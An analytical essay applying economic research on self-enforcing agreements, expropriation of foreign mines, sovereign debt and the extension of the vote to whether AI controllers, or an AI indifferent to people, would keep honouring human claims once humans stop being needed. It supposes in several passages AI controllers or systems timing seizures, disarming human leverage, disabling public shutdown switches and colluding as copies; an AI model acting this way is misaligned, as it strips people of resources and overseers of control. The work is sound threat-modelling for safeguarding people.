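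## Can an agreement hold once one side is no longer needed?

A shopkeeper pays her supplier on time because she wants next month's delivery. Such bargains need no court or sense of obligation. They can protect a weak party from a much stronger one, but only while the stronger party still gains from dealing with the weaker one.

### When breaking a promise pays

Telser (1980), in *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements*, gave the basic rule. Nobody outside the agreement decides whether a breach has occurred or sets a penalty. Each party stops cooperating if, and only if, its immediate gain from stopping exceeds the present value of what it expects to gain by continuing. In symbols, the agreement holds if:

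G ≤ v × δ ÷ (1 − δ)

G is the one-time gain from breaking the agreement, v is the yearly value of the cooperation that would end, and δ is again the discount factor. When δ is 0.9, future cooperation is worth nine times its yearly value.

Suppose the controllers of AI could seize shares worth 30 from the public, but people would then never deal with them again. If people's cooperation is worth 5 a year to the controllers, seizing the shares would cost them 45, so they leave the shares alone. If automation reduces that value to 2 a year, seizure would cost them only 18, so they take the shares. Seizure becomes profitable once cooperation is worth less than about 3.3 a year.

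The controllers can also choose when to seize the shares. Suppose cooperation is worth 5 this year and everyone expects its value to fall by a fifth every year. All future cooperation is then worth about 12.9, less than the 30 the controllers would gain by seizing the shares, so they can't credibly promise to respect the shares for ever. But they still gain by waiting a year, because they will then get both the 30 and cooperation worth 4, which together are worth 30.6 today. They seize the shares next year, when waiting another year would be worth only 29.9. Their perfect record until then is evidence only that people have been useful so far.

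People who foresaw when they would no longer be needed might stop cooperating before then. They would have no reason to keep supplying anything the controllers could seize, and once they stopped, the controllers could seize what they wanted without losing any further cooperation.

Deterrence also depends on people noticing a breach. In the basic model in *Relational Incentive Contracts* (Malcomson, 2010), halving the chance of detection doubles the temptation to cheat. Controllers who stood to gain 30 by cheating and lose 45 if caught would cheat if they expected to get away with it more than a third of the time. This makes quietly shrinking a public stake, for example by paying inflated fees to a company that insiders own, more attractive than openly seizing it.

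Real businesses seem to follow this logic. In *Relational Contracts*, Macchiavello and Morjaria (2023) describe their research on Kenyan rose growers, who can sell at a Dutch auction or directly to foreign buyers under informal agreements. Growers are most tempted to abandon their regular buyers around Valentine's Day, when auction prices are about 40% higher than usual. Macchiavello and Morjaria used the quantities that growers and buyers still traded with each other that week to estimate that the average relationship was worth nearly four times its weekly turnover. They also review a study of about 800 coffee contracts, which found that when the world price rose unexpectedly, exporters who had promised coffee at a fixed price defaulted more often, while those whose price moved with the market did not. About half of the defaults appeared to be deliberate.

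Gil and Marion (2013), in *Self-Enforcing Agreements and Relational Contracting*, studied highway contracts in California. Contractors who had worked with local subcontractors before made lower bids, except in places and periods with little upcoming work. Past cooperation seems to have been valuable only because the firms expected more of it. But no firm in the study was powerful enough to do without all its partners, so the study is weak evidence about how a much stronger party would behave.

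### The mine and the host country

A foreign company that builds a mine is in much the same position as people who help to build an AI economy. In 1971 the economist Raymond Vernon named the company's problem the "obsolescing bargain". *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) explains that the host government offers generous terms at first because the company can still invest elsewhere. Once the company has built shafts and railways that it can't take home, and local firms have learned the business, the government can raise the company's taxes or take the mine.

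In this comparison, people are in the company's position and the controllers are in the host government's. People supply publicly funded research, land, electricity, political permission and the writing used to train AI. They can't take back the research or the writing once the controllers have used it.

Chile nationalised its copper mines in 1971. The American company Kennecott, which had formed alliances inside and outside the country, got nearly full compensation. Another American company, Anaconda, had no domestic allies and got nothing.

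Many factories fared better than mines. Mexico's government had the most power over foreign carmakers before they arrived. Afterwards, local businesses came to depend on the carmakers, which could also keep offering new technology. Eden and colleagues report that most scholars in their field think Vernon's theory is no longer useful because such bargains seldom collapsed, but Eden and colleagues would keep a broader version of it. However, these companies often kept their terms by continuing to supply something the host country couldn't produce itself, and people whom AI could fully replace would have nothing similar to offer.

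*Foreign Direct Investment and the Risk of Expropriation* (Thomas and Worrall, working paper 1990, published 1994) models how a company can limit its exposure to confiscation by a government. Each year, the company decides how much to invest, and the government can then confiscate everything the project produces. If it does, the company never invests again. The government would certainly confiscate in a known final year, so the company wouldn't invest that year. With no final year, the company does best by starting with a small investment and delaying the government's income. A government that is owed a lot has more to lose by confiscating, so the company can safely invest more the next year.

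In one of their examples, half of all years produce nothing and each year counts for seven eighths as much as the one before. Their equations imply that the company begins with about 26% of the ideal investment, then raises it to 43%, 71% and 100% after the first, second and third productive years. The government receives nothing until the third productive year. From the start, the company's expected future returns decline while the government's rise.

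People could copy this by releasing what they control a little at a time and letting the AI controllers collect most of their reward later. But the government in the model can never run the project alone, whereas the controllers may learn to manage without people. People's share would also shrink over time. *The Time Structure of Self-Enforcing Agreements* (Ray, 2002) proves that all efficient agreements in a broad class eventually give the party able to break them the best terms that any such agreement could. If the controllers are that party, people would do well at first and end up with the least that an efficient agreement allows.

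Governments' actual seizures fit the theory fairly well. Thomas and Worrall cite a count showing that 76 developing countries forced at least 1,535 foreign firms to give up their holdings between 1960 and 1976. These firms held 4.4% of the foreign-owned assets in those countries. There were no major cases from 1978 until Thomas and Worrall wrote. Some of the earlier seizures followed revolutions or independence, as in Cuba and Angola, and had more to do with politics than profit. But Thomas and Worrall think many had economic motives, and that a glut of raw materials later made mines and oilfields less worth seizing.

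Tomz and Wright (2008) argue that opportunistic governments are most tempted to seize investors' assets in a boom, when the payments due to investors are highest, though leaders may also seize assets in desperation during a slump. When energy prices rose again, Bolivia took control of its gas fields in 2006 and Venezuela took majority stakes in large oil projects in 2007. An AI boom could be more dangerous than an oil boom, because it might increase the value of the public's claims while making people less necessary. A windfall clause is especially exposed because its largest payments fall due in such a boom.

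### How much leverage is enough?

Mohseni turns the question into a test. Proposition 1 of the model concerns an AI that doesn't care about people at all. Such an AI will agree to leave them at least as well off as they were before AI only if:

dependence + imposable cost > share needed

Dependence is the fraction of its output the AI would lose without people's cooperation. The imposable cost is the damage people could do if bargaining failed, as a fraction of the most the AI could produce. The share needed is the part of all resources that would give people their old standard of living. In Mohseni's formula, that share is one third if AI makes resources three times as productive in human hands, and one tenth if it makes them ten times as productive. The other numbers in this table are invented.

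| Situation | Dependence | Imposable cost | Total | Share needed | Can people stay as well off? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI still needs many workers | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.33 | Yes |
| AI needs few workers | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.33 | No |
| AI needs few workers, but resources are more productive | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | Yes |
| AI needs nobody and fears nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | No |

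As in the earlier example of the growing pie, growth helps in the third case, where people still have a little leverage, but not in the fourth, where they have none.

Passing the test makes a good agreement possible, but people may still not get one. A tough enough negotiator will leave them only the larger of two amounts: what they could get without an agreement, or what they need to keep working. Mohseni tried 16,384 combinations of assumptions. A good agreement was possible in 62% of them, but people got one in only 37%. These figures depend on the ranges Mohseni chose, so they are not forecasts.

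The kind of leverage people have also matters. If the AI depends on them enough, it gains from the relationship and has a reason to preserve it. If their leverage comes only from the damage they could do, the AI pays them just to avoid a fight. It would be better off without them, and would gain by finding a way to disarm them.

Failing the test would not necessarily make people destitute. Mohseni accepts that an AI that could achieve all its goals without touching human resources might let people keep what they already had. That would help someone with a farm more than the citizen of 2046, who lives on a payment from the AI economy that there would no longer be a reason to send.

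### Why being needed may not be enough

Even if AI depends heavily on human work, most workers may gain little from it. Mohseni's Proposition 8 covers an input that several identical groups can supply. Suppose an AI company needs one town to maintain its machines, the service is worth 100 to the company, and two towns could provide it. Each town would have 5 without the contract. If the first town asks for 60, the second can offer 50, and they keep undercutting each other until the price is 5. The winning town is then no better off than the loser, even though the company still needs one of them.

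Together the towns could ask for nearly 100. People therefore need an organisation that controls the whole supply, such as a union that every worker joins or a state that issues all the permits. It has to stop its members from making private deals, and it may not share the proceeds with anyone outside it. Competition among AI companies would also help by bidding up the price of human work. But Mohseni shows that the companies would never bid more than the work adds to their output, and that amount falls to zero as AI becomes independent.

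### What could people hold back?

One remedy is to deliver in stages. Thomas and Worrall cite evidence that chemical companies split up their investments, even though this was less efficient, so that they would always have something new to offer a host government. After Imperial Oil cancelled a Canadian tar sands project in 1981, it resumed the work in six stages. A government could likewise approve data centres in small groups, approving each new group only after AI companies had handed over the shares or money due for the previous one.

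Staging protects people only while the companies still want the next stage. It also works badly for permanent assets, because they accumulate until they are worth seizing. Suppose people hand over assets in blocks worth 5, and the companies would lose cooperation worth 18 by seizing them. Three blocks are safe because they are worth only 15, but a fourth brings the total to 20. Operating licences and electricity contracts that expire every year suit staging better than research or training data, which a company can keep using after relations break down. Staging slows construction and reduces investment, and companies might move to a country that doesn't require it, but slower construction would also give engineers more time to find dangerous faults.

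The controllers could also put down a deposit that they would lose if they broke the agreement. In the earlier example, they would seize 30 because they had only 18 to lose. With a deposit worth 15 to them, they would have 33 to lose and would keep the agreement. Firms already use advance payment in a similar way. In research that Macchiavello and Morjaria review, importers in countries with weak contract enforcement typically paid first, and relied less on advance payment once they had built a relationship with the exporter.

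A deposit is hard to keep effective for decades. Once the controllers get it back, it no longer deters them. If they can never get it back, they lose only its income by breaking the agreement, so the deposit has to be larger. It also has to grow with the value of whatever they could seize, and money held in the deposit can't go into research or equipment. Above all, the deposit has to stay beyond the controllers' reach, because if they could eventually overpower or bribe the custodian, they could take it along with everything else.

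People might instead keep control of some of the inputs AI needs. Foreign companies have protected themselves by using technology that is hard to run without their help, or by spreading one production process over several countries. A government could, for example, require chip factories and power stations to employ human workers. Mohseni advises governments to track how much of the labour, chips and power that AI uses still depends on people.

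How long people keep their leverage depends on why they are needed. If no machine can do their work, their leverage lasts until someone invents one that can. American farmers kept horses and mules while they needed them, and most of those animals disappeared after tractors and motor vehicles arrived. If machines could do the work but the law reserves it for people, their leverage lasts only as long as someone enforces the law, so that leverage can't also be the reason the controllers obey the law. The law would become more expensive to keep as machines improved, and a country that repealed it could produce more cheaply than one that kept it. Human operators might catch some dangerous faults, but they would also make mistakes that machines wouldn't.

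The last option is to keep a way to inflict losses, such as public control of the electricity supply to data centres or the owner-operated switches that Trammell and Ho describe. Mohseni points out that this is the only leverage left once AI doesn't need people, so it could outlast the other three. But its strength depends on the share of AI's potential output that people can threaten, so it would have to grow as fast as AI production. If a fully independent AI didn't care about people, they would have to be able to destroy more than a third of its potential output to secure a third of all resources.

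A power that large would have the same dangers as those switches, and a hostile state or political faction could also seize it. The controllers would have a strong reason to disable it first.

Penalties can fail even when the side imposing them is much stronger. In 1962 the US Congress passed the Hickenlooper Amendment, which required the president to cut off aid to countries that seized American property without compensation. According to Thomas and Worrall, the United States applied it only once, in 1963, after Sri Lanka nationalised the petrol distribution businesses of three American companies. With no aid left to lose, Sri Lanka took over nearly all the others. A public authority that could suspend one data centre for a week, then several for a month, would still have something to threaten after the first breach, and would do less damage if it acted by mistake.

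## Why do governments repay debts that no court can enforce?

Lenders have few ways to punish a foreign government that breaks a debt agreement. They cannot have its ministries seized or ask a bankruptcy court to close the country down. Yet in a typical year about nine in ten governments meet their obligations to foreign lenders. People with a claim on AI wealth may one day be in the same position, owed money by a party that nobody can force to pay, so it is useful to know why governments usually repay.

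Lenders do fairly well even when a government can't or won't pay in full. The government usually offers a restructuring, which replaces the old debt with new debt worth less. In *Sovereign Defaults*, Cruces and Trebesch (2011) calculated that foreign banks and bondholders lost an average of 37% of the debt's value in 180 restructurings by 68 countries between 1970 and 2010. Lenders to American companies lost an average of 64% in restructurings, although courts do enforce company debts. The comparison is rough, because a failing company may have little left to hand over, while a government in trouble can still tax a whole country. But the average loss was 87% in 23 restructurings that the World Bank helped very poor countries finance.

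### The threat of losing credit

Eaton and Gersovitz argued in *Poor-Country Borrowing in Private Financial Markets and the Repudiation Issue* (1981), and in a more mathematical paper the same year, that governments repay because they need future loans. A government's income rises and falls with harvests, oil prices and wars, and a loan in a bad year lets it avoid drastic cuts. If lenders refuse to lend to anyone who has defaulted, a government will repay as long as future loans are worth more to it than the money it owes. This applies the rule for self-enforcing agreements to credit, and lenders can use it to decide how much to lend.

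Bulow and Rogoff argued in *A Constant Recontracting Model of Sovereign Debt* (1989) and a companion paper that this threat is too weak, because a defaulter can save the money it didn't repay. Suppose a country's harvests alternate between good and bad, and lenders charge 5% a year. After a good harvest, the country owes 105, including interest. It pays 25, leaving 80. A year later, the debt has grown to 84, the harvest fails, and the country borrows 16, bringing the debt back to 100. The two sides could repeat this indefinitely.

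Now suppose the country refuses to pay after a good harvest, and nobody ever lends to it again. It still has the 25. It spends 5 and deposits 20 in a foreign bank, which also pays 5%. When the next harvest fails, it withdraws 21. After the next good harvest it deposits another 20.

| Harvest | If the country keeps paying | If it defaults and saves | Gain from defaulting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Pays lenders 25 | Deposits 20 | 5 |
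| Bad | Borrows 16 | Withdraws 21 | 5 |

The country gains 5 every year, which is the interest on the 100 it no longer owes, and it never needs another loan. Real harvests are less regular, and two bad ones in a row would empty the account. In Bulow and Rogoff's general version, the country therefore uses the money to buy insurance, paid for in advance, that pays out whenever lenders would have helped. Lenders who foresee this won't lend. So if a defaulter can still save and insure itself abroad on ordinary terms, the loss of future loans can't support lending by itself.

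*Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989) cites research showing that medieval states mostly honoured their debts, but that several repudiated them when a second and usually larger source of funds appeared. Edward I of England confiscated the wealth of the country's Jews in the late thirteenth century, after Italian merchants began to operate on a larger scale and could supply the money instead. Philip IV of France did the same to the Templars, a wealthy religious order, when he too could get money elsewhere.

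North and Weingast add that rulers care less about their reputation when they are fighting for survival, because a defeated ruler has no use for good credit. Weidenmier (2004), in *Gunboats, Reputation, and Sovereign Repayment*, found an exception in the Confederacy, the breakaway government of the American South. In March 1865, weeks before its capital fell, it was still paying what it owed on bonds sold in England. It had issued most of those bonds to settle overdue bills with arms suppliers who had stopped giving it credit. Even a government close to defeat may therefore pay creditors who can withhold weapons it needs. But the bonds covered less than 2% of the Confederacy's spending, so this kind of leverage supported very little lending.

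### What default costs a borrower

For thirty years, most studies found that defaulters paid little extra to borrow again and often regained access to credit within two years. Cruces and Trebesch suspected that these studies had missed the effect of default on later borrowing by treating all defaults alike, whether lenders lost a tenth of their money or nine tenths. They compared monthly bond prices for 47 countries between 1993 and 2010, including 23 that had restructured their debts.

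A country whose lenders had lost 22 percentage points more of their money paid about 1.5 percentage points more interest in the first year after the restructuring, and still 0.7 points more in the fourth and fifth years. It was also about half as likely to borrow from foreign lenders again in any given year. Cruces and Trebesch allowed for differences in debt, growth, inflation and politics, but they acknowledge that countries imposing heavy losses may have had other problems that also worried lenders.

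The extra interest alone would not deter many governments. A country that owed 100 would save 22 by imposing the larger loss. If it then borrowed another 100 and paid the full 1.5 points extra for five years, the extra interest would total only 7.5. Exclusion from borrowing could cost much more, depending on how badly the country needs loans. Marc Flandreau and Frédéric Zumer reached a similar conclusion about the decades before 1914, when the penalty was about 0.9 percentage points a year after a settlement and half that after ten years.

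### Gunboats, trade and lawsuits

Before 1914, lenders' own governments sometimes collected debts by force. *Supersanctions and Sovereign Debt Repayment* (Mitchener and Weidenmier, 2005) counts 43 defaults between 1870 and 1913. After 12 of these, foreign powers used or threatened military force or took control of the country's finances, as they did in Egypt, Greece and Turkey. After another six, private creditors took over assets such as railways and public land. Once foreign powers intervened, the interest premium lenders demanded fell by about 8 percentage points on average, and countries spent almost no further time in default.

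Tomz (2007) studied three centuries of lending and found that reputation had consistently guided both lending and repayment. He found little evidence that creditors had forced governments to repay through military threats, trade sanctions or joint refusals to lend.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. When foreign officials collect a country's customs revenue, they take the money themselves instead of relying on the country to keep its promise. This explains why lenders trusted such a country more, but it doesn't show how many other governments paid because they feared the same treatment. Mitchener and Weidenmier also report that powerful countries usually intervened where they had strategic or military interests, so some interventions may have had little to do with debt. Of the 43 defaults, 25 led to no sanction of either kind.

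The evidence for deliberate trade sanctions is weaker still. The economist Andrew Rose found that in recent decades trade between defaulters and their creditors fell by about 8% a year after a default, and the effect lasted at least 15 years. But José Martinez and Guido Sandleris found no additional decline in trade with creditor countries once they accounted for the defaulter's trade with all countries. Mitchener and Weidenmier studied nearly 9,000 pairs of trading countries before 1914 and found that trade declined after default only where foreign powers had sent gunboats or taken control of the defaulter's finances.

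Lawsuits have become a more serious threat since the 1970s, as American and British courts are now more willing to hear claims against foreign governments. *Sovereign defaults in court* (Schumacher, Trebesch and Enderlein, 2018) documents 158 lawsuits that creditors filed in the two countries against 34 defaulting governments between 1976 and 2010. Creditors sued in fewer than a tenth of debt crises in the 1980s and early 1990s, but in about half of recent ones. Hedge funds, which buy the debt cheaply and then sue for the full amount, bring two thirds of new cases.

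A New York court can't collect taxes in Buenos Aires, but it can block dollar payments that pass through New York. In years when creditors were suing a government and trying to seize its assets, that government borrowed almost nothing abroad. Companies from the same countries kept borrowing abroad, which suggests that the lawsuits, rather than a general distrust of the country, kept the governments from borrowing. After years of litigation, Argentina defaulted a second time in 2014 and paid more than $10 billion in 2016 to creditors who had refused its earlier offers. In the first half of 2017, Venezuela was still paying its bondholders in full, even though its people lacked basic food and medicine and the government had stopped paying most other creditors. According to press reports, the main reason was fear of lawsuits.

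Lawsuits also weaken Bulow and Rogoff's argument that reputation alone can't make countries repay, because a country can't safely replace its lenders with a foreign savings account if those lenders can seize the account.

### Lenders who share power

Lenders may be safer if they help to run the government that owes them money. Early in the seventeenth century, English kings often used threats to get loans and repaid them when it suited them. In 1604 and 1605 the Crown borrowed £111,891, nominally for one year, and still owed £20,363 of it in December 1609.

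After the Glorious Revolution of 1688, the Crown needed Parliament's consent to change the terms of its agreements. Parliament represented people with wealth, so the king could not default without the approval of people like his lenders. North and Weingast report that government borrowing grew more than tenfold between 1688 and 1697, and they conclude that lenders had become much more confident of repayment.

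The cost of borrowing fits this conclusion less well. Sussman and Yafeh, in a later paper also called *Constitutions and Commitment*, found that lenders kept demanding a high premium for the risk of default, and that this premium even rose in the decades after 1688. England was also at war with France for most of those nine years and badly needed money. A government can borrow more by paying high interest, even if lenders don't trust it more. Cox (2012), in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, defends the revolution's importance but credits a different set of reforms.

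Even on the favourable reading, the new arrangement protected people who already had property and influence. Most English people had no vote and held no government debt, but they helped to pay the interest through taxes on beer, salt and other everyday goods.

Many modern governments owe much of their debt to their own banks, pension funds and voters. A default could ruin the banks and anger voters, so a government has domestic reasons to repay. Foreign lenders can benefit too if they hold the same debt.

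### Selling a claim to somebody the debtor will pay

*Sovereign Risk and Secondary Markets* (Broner, Martin and Ventura, 2010) shows how foreign lenders might get their money back from a government that cares only about its own citizens. In the paper's basic model, these lenders can't impose any penalty, but they can still sell the debt.

Suppose a foreigner holds a bond that promises 100, and everyone knows that the government won't pay foreigners but expects it to pay its own citizens. The foreigner would accept any price, so a citizen who bought the bond for 60 would make a profit of 40. But another citizen would offer 70, and competition would push the price up to 100. Citizens would be richer as a group if they all refused to buy, but each of them gains by buying. By the time payment falls due, the foreigners have sold at full value and citizens own all the debt. Cancelling it would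 only take money from some citizens and give it to others, so the government pays.

The government can prevent this if it acts soon enough, either by forbidding its citizens to buy the debt or by announcing, before they buy it, that it will pay nobody. If it makes the announcement, it must also cancel what it owes to citizens, because if it kept paying citizens, foreigners would sell the debt to them. If its citizens depend heavily on these payments, the government may therefore decide to pay everyone.

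The mechanism also needs many small buyers who compete. If all the borrowers in a country act as one, they refuse to buy back their own debt, its price falls to zero, and nobody lends to them. Broner and colleagues consider a case with one large borrower and many small ones. If the small borrowers could afford only a quarter of the debt at its full price, the paper's equations imply that it sells for half that price (the square root of a quarter). The price falls towards zero as the small borrowers' money does. Lenders gain nothing by organising, because what they get depends on competition among the buyers.

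Some evidence fits this account. Broner and colleagues cite Tomz's finding that countries borrowing through both bonds and bank loans defaulted much more often on the loans, which are harder to resell. They also review research finding that governments in recent defaults did not generally treat foreign creditors worse than domestic ones. But the first finding could have nothing to do with resale, because a few banks are also easier to negotiate with than thousands of bondholders.

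### Would the same pressures protect claims on AI wealth?

All this research is about governments, so applying it to AI takes some guesswork. AI companies' need for credit probably protects people for now, because building AI takes enormous sums and a company that cheated its investors this year would struggle to raise money next year. Once AI's earnings cover the cost of its expansion, however, its controllers may have no more use for people's savings than Edward I had for his old lenders. Bulow and Rogoff's argument would also become stronger, because controllers who stopped paying the citizen of 2046 could spend the money on machines that did whatever they still needed from people, and so default would help make her dispensable.

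The breach might not scare other investors into withdrawing their money. Italian bankers kept lending to English kings after Edward I's confiscations, and in the 1340s his grandson, Edward III, failed to repay the largest of these lenders.

Courts might protect people for longer, because controllers could still need foreign banks, ports and chip factories after they stop needing foreign savings. A public AI fund could copy the bondholders by signing its contracts under the law of several countries and demanding collateral there. When Greece restructured its debts in 2012, private holders of Greek-law bonds had to accept new bonds with less than half the face value. Schumacher and colleagues note that Greece has been repaying €6.4 billion of foreign-law bonds in full to holders who refused the deal.

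But a legislature can close its courts to creditors. In 2010 Britain banned lawsuits against poor countries that were receiving debt relief. The aim was humane, but a legislature that depended on AI companies could protect those companies in the same way. The threat of a frozen bank account would deter an AI system acting on its own goals only while it had to buy things from people.

The English case suggests that controllers would protect the kinds of claim they held themselves. If many companies and funds owned AI and lent to one another, they would probably want firm rules against cancelling debts. Other people would benefit from those rules if they held the same kind of claim, though most English people in the 1690s held no such claim.

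The citizen could benefit from selling her doubtful claim if there were still many rival buyers whom the controllers wanted to pay. But if a single company ran the AI economy, or if many copies of one AI system acted together, no buyers would compete for her claim and it would be worth nothing. A ban on selling would protect her from selling her shares too cheaply, but it would also stop her from selling a claim she doubted. And if she did sell, she would have to put the money into something else that somebody would honour.

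Citizens might do better to keep their claims and hold the same kind as people the controllers wouldn't dare cheat. Suppose the controllers owe 100 a year, of which 30 goes to ordinary citizens and 70 to foreign governments, suppliers and military officers. Special "citizen shares" would be as easy to cancel as to tax, and cancelling them would save 30. If everyone holds the same shares, cancelling them would also bring the controllers into conflict with the governments, suppliers and officers. This protection doesn't require citizens to have any power of their own, which makes it the most useful idea in this literature for people who expect to lose theirs. If the powerful owners were AI systems, the protection would depend on whether those systems respected property.

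The controllers would try to separate the owners, and a small difference between them might be enough. Broner and colleagues imagine a country whose people are identical except that some are named Dupont and others Dupond. That difference lets the government enforce the debts of one group and ignore those of the other. Similarly, before Greece imposed losses on private bondholders in 2012, it gave the European Central Bank new bonds in exchange for its old ones, sparing the holder it could least risk offending.

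In the example, the controllers could cancel every share and privately pay the powerful owners 75 a year. Those owners would gain 5, the controllers would save 25, and the citizens would get nothing. Such a deal is harder to arrange if there are many powerful owners, they live under different governments, and they suspect that the next deal will leave them out. Pooled funds could make it harder still by hiding their members' names from the companies that pay the funds, although whoever kept the list of members could sell it.

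## Did giving poor people the vote make redistribution a lasting promise?

In the nineteenth century, the rich minorities who governed several European countries gave the vote to people who were likely to tax them. In Britain, taxes rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to about 19% in 1927 (Acemoglu and Robinson 2000, *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*). Before they could vote, these people, unlike the state's lenders, shared few claims with the powerful, but they could sometimes frighten the government.

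Acemoglu and Robinson argue that the vote solved a commitment problem. In their model, a rich elite governs a poor majority. In most years the poor are too disorganised to revolt, but now and then, perhaps during a slump or after a lost war, they could overthrow the elite and take its property. The elite can calm them with money, but the poor know it will have no reason to keep paying once the danger passes. If money isn't enough, the elite can give the poor the vote, which lets them tax the rich in quiet years too.

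### Why a passing threat can win more

In this invented example, a revolt is worth 50 to the poor, counting all future years. The elite can pay them up to 10 in a year when revolt threatens, and pays them nothing in a quiet year. The vote would bring them 8 every year. The discount factor is again 0.9, so payments in all future years are together worth nine times the average yearly payment.

| How often the poor can threaten revolt | Value of the elite's promises | Value of the vote | Value of revolt |
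|---|---|---|---|
| One year in five | 10 + 18 = 28 | 80 | 50 |
| Four years in five | 10 + 72 = 82 | 80 | 50 |

If threats come in one year of five, the poor expect an average of only 2 a year after this year's payment. The promises are worth less than a revolt, so the elite has to extend the vote. If threats come in four years of five, the promises are worth more than a revolt and the elite can keep its power. Paying about 6 in each year of threat, instead of the full 10, would be enough. That averages roughly 5 a year, compared with 8 under the vote. The dividing line is a threat in four years of every nine.

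Oddly, in Acemoglu and Robinson's model, people who can rarely threaten the elite win the stronger guarantee, which is the vote. A well-organised group can soon punish the elite for breaking a promise, so it can trust promises and may never get the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson think this explains why Germany, which had the largest socialist party in Europe, introduced social insurance in the nineteenth century without giving real power to an elected parliament, while Britain and France, with weaker labour movements, extended the vote. The three cases fit the theory but are too few to rule out other explanations.

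The elite might also try to put off the vote, by paying 10 now and promising the vote at the next threat. If the poor in the one-in-five case believed this, the offer would be worth about 61 to them and they would accept it. But the elite would have the same reason for delay next time, so they would be unwise to believe it. (Acemoglu and Robinson later corrected their formal result in *Why did the West Extend the Franchise? A Correction* (2018).)

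People who are permanently losing their leverage are in a worse position. If they can never threaten anyone again, a payment of 10 is worth exactly 10, and a vote promised for the next crisis is worth nothing. They should therefore insist on decision rights immediately, provided nobody can take those rights back.

### Did fear of revolt win the vote?

As part of their historical case, Acemoglu and Robinson quote Earl Grey, the British prime minister who carried the Reform Act of 1832, as saying that the reform was meant "to prevent the necessity of revolution". Osborne (2017), in *Comment on a passage in "Why did the West extend the franchise?"*, shows that the full quotation joins statements from two different occasions. Osborne also argues that by "revolution" Grey meant a sweeping change such as universal suffrage, not an uprising. The remark is therefore poor evidence for their case,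 but there are better tests.

Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, studied the riots of 1830 and 1831, in which English farm labourers burned haystacks and smashed threshing machines. Most of the riots happened between two general elections, and the second election was in effect a referendum on reform. Aidt and Franck mapped 2,818 riots, counted the riots within 10 kilometres of each of the 244 English constituencies, and compared the counts with the share of seats won by pro-reform politicians, mostly from the Whig party.

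Each additional riot nearby was associated with an increase of about 0.47 percentage points in the reformers' share of seats. In the average constituency, that share rose from 42.9% in 1830 to 56.6% in 1831. Aidt and Franck's simplest estimate is that the riots alone would have raised it to 48.1%. They describe this as about half of the increase, though by their own figures it is closer to two fifths. Using other methods, they attribute most or all of the increase to the riots. One of these methods uses each constituency's travelling distance from the Kent village where the riots began, because the unrest spread along the roads. The riots didn't predict the result of the 1830 election, which suggests that they weren't more common in places that already favoured reform.

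This is good evidence that voters who saw violence nearby became more willing to accept reform, but weaker evidence that the reform was a promise to the farm labourers who had frightened them. The labourers didn't get the vote in 1832. The Act raised the electorate from about 2–3% of the English population to 4–6%, mostly by admitting people with some property. In Acemoglu and Robinson's basic model, a reform that leaves the poor a minority of voters is not a commitment to them.

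A radical newspaper, the *Poor Man's Guardian*, made this point at the time in an article that Osborne reprints. It compared the government to a rich man who owes twenty men a sovereign each. He pays the five strongest, cleverest and most influential in full, and asks them to keep the other fifteen away. The controllers of AI could do something similar by giving votes or shares to engineers, officers and investors, whose help everyone else would need in order to resist.

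Members of Parliament may also have reacted differently from the voters. *What motivates an oligarchic elite to democratize?* (Aidt and Franck, 2019) examines the vote of March 1831, when reform passed the House of Commons by 302 to 301. Peaceful campaigning and mass support played an important part. Violence had some influence on members when it happened in towns, but not in the countryside.

### Russian peasants and their seats

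None of this tests the odd result about how often people can threaten revolt, but *Collective Action and Representation in Autocracies* (Dower, Finkel and colleagues, 2017) does, using evidence from imperial Russia. In 1864 the tsar created local assemblies that could raise taxes and pay for schools and health care. The law fixed how many seats the peasants got in each district, and the numbers varied widely. Dower and colleagues compared the peasants' share of seats in 365 districts with the number of years between 1851 and 1863 in which each district had unrest.

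Peasants got fewer seats where they had rebelled more often, as the theory predicts. In a simple comparison the difference was small, about one percentage point between a fairly quiet district and a fairly troubled one. But the records of unrest are patchy, which can hide a real effect. Dower and colleagues therefore used only the differences in unrest that they could predict from how common serfdom had been. On this estimate, the peasants' share of seats fell from 48.3% in a fairly quiet district to 38.5% in a fairly troubled one. They got similar results when they predicted unrest from religious divisions. The larger estimate is right only if serfdom affected the allocation of seats through unrest alone, once they had allowed for population, soil and distance from Moscow.

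Officials may simply have distrusted rebellious peasants. In Solikamsk, a district with a history of large uprisings, they gave the landowning gentry more seats than there were nobles eligible to fill them. In two peaceful districts with similar numbers of nobles, they let peasants dominate the assembly.

Dower and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations by looking at school-building between 1860 and 1880. If assemblies served as a promise of future spending, unrest should have won peasants more schools mainly in districts without an assembly, where the government had no other way to calm them. Instead, the link between unrest and new schools was more negative in those districts. So the Russian evidence supports the theory's prediction about who gets representation but contradicts its explanation. It also suggests that governments may give people facing powerful AI the least say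 when they seem most likely to resist.

### Did the elite want better drains?

*Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?* (Lizzeri and Persico, 2004) offers an explanation that doesn't depend on a threat of revolt. When few people can vote, politicians win elections by doing favours for voters who might change sides. As more people gain the vote, these favours become too expensive, and politicians do better by promising services that everyone uses.

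In a simplified version of their argument, a town has a budget of 100 and 100 voters, of whom 30 might change sides. A politician can give each of those 30 a favour worth about 3.3, or build a sewer worth 1.5 to everybody. The favours attract more swing voters, so the politician chooses them and the other 70 voters get nothing. If the electorate grows to 1,000 and 300 might change sides, each favour is worth only about 0.33, so the politician builds the sewer instead. The 70 original voters who got nothing before are now better off, even if they care nothing for the new voters.

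British spending fits this account well. Local government's share of public spending rose from 17% in 1790 to 41% in 1890, and much of the increase paid for sewers, clean water and paved roads. These were badly needed in large provincial cities, where life expectancy was only 29 years in the 1830s. Cholera killed about 32,000 people in England in 1831 and 1832. Welfare spending fell from a peak of 2% of national income in 1820 to less than 1% for most of the rest of the century.

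Britain introduced government-financed pensions and health and unemployment insurance between 1906 and 1914, about forty years after the reform of 1867. That delay fits poorly with the idea that the vote was a promise of redistribution. In the invented example, a delay of five years before the first payment would cut the value of the vote from 80 to 47, less than the value of a revolt. But some benefits came sooner. The proportion of ten-year-olds in school rose from 40% in 1870 to 100% in 1900, and Parliament strengthened workers' rights, which may have raised wages. Lizzeri and Persico regard their account as a complement to the theory of revolt, and both could easily be true.

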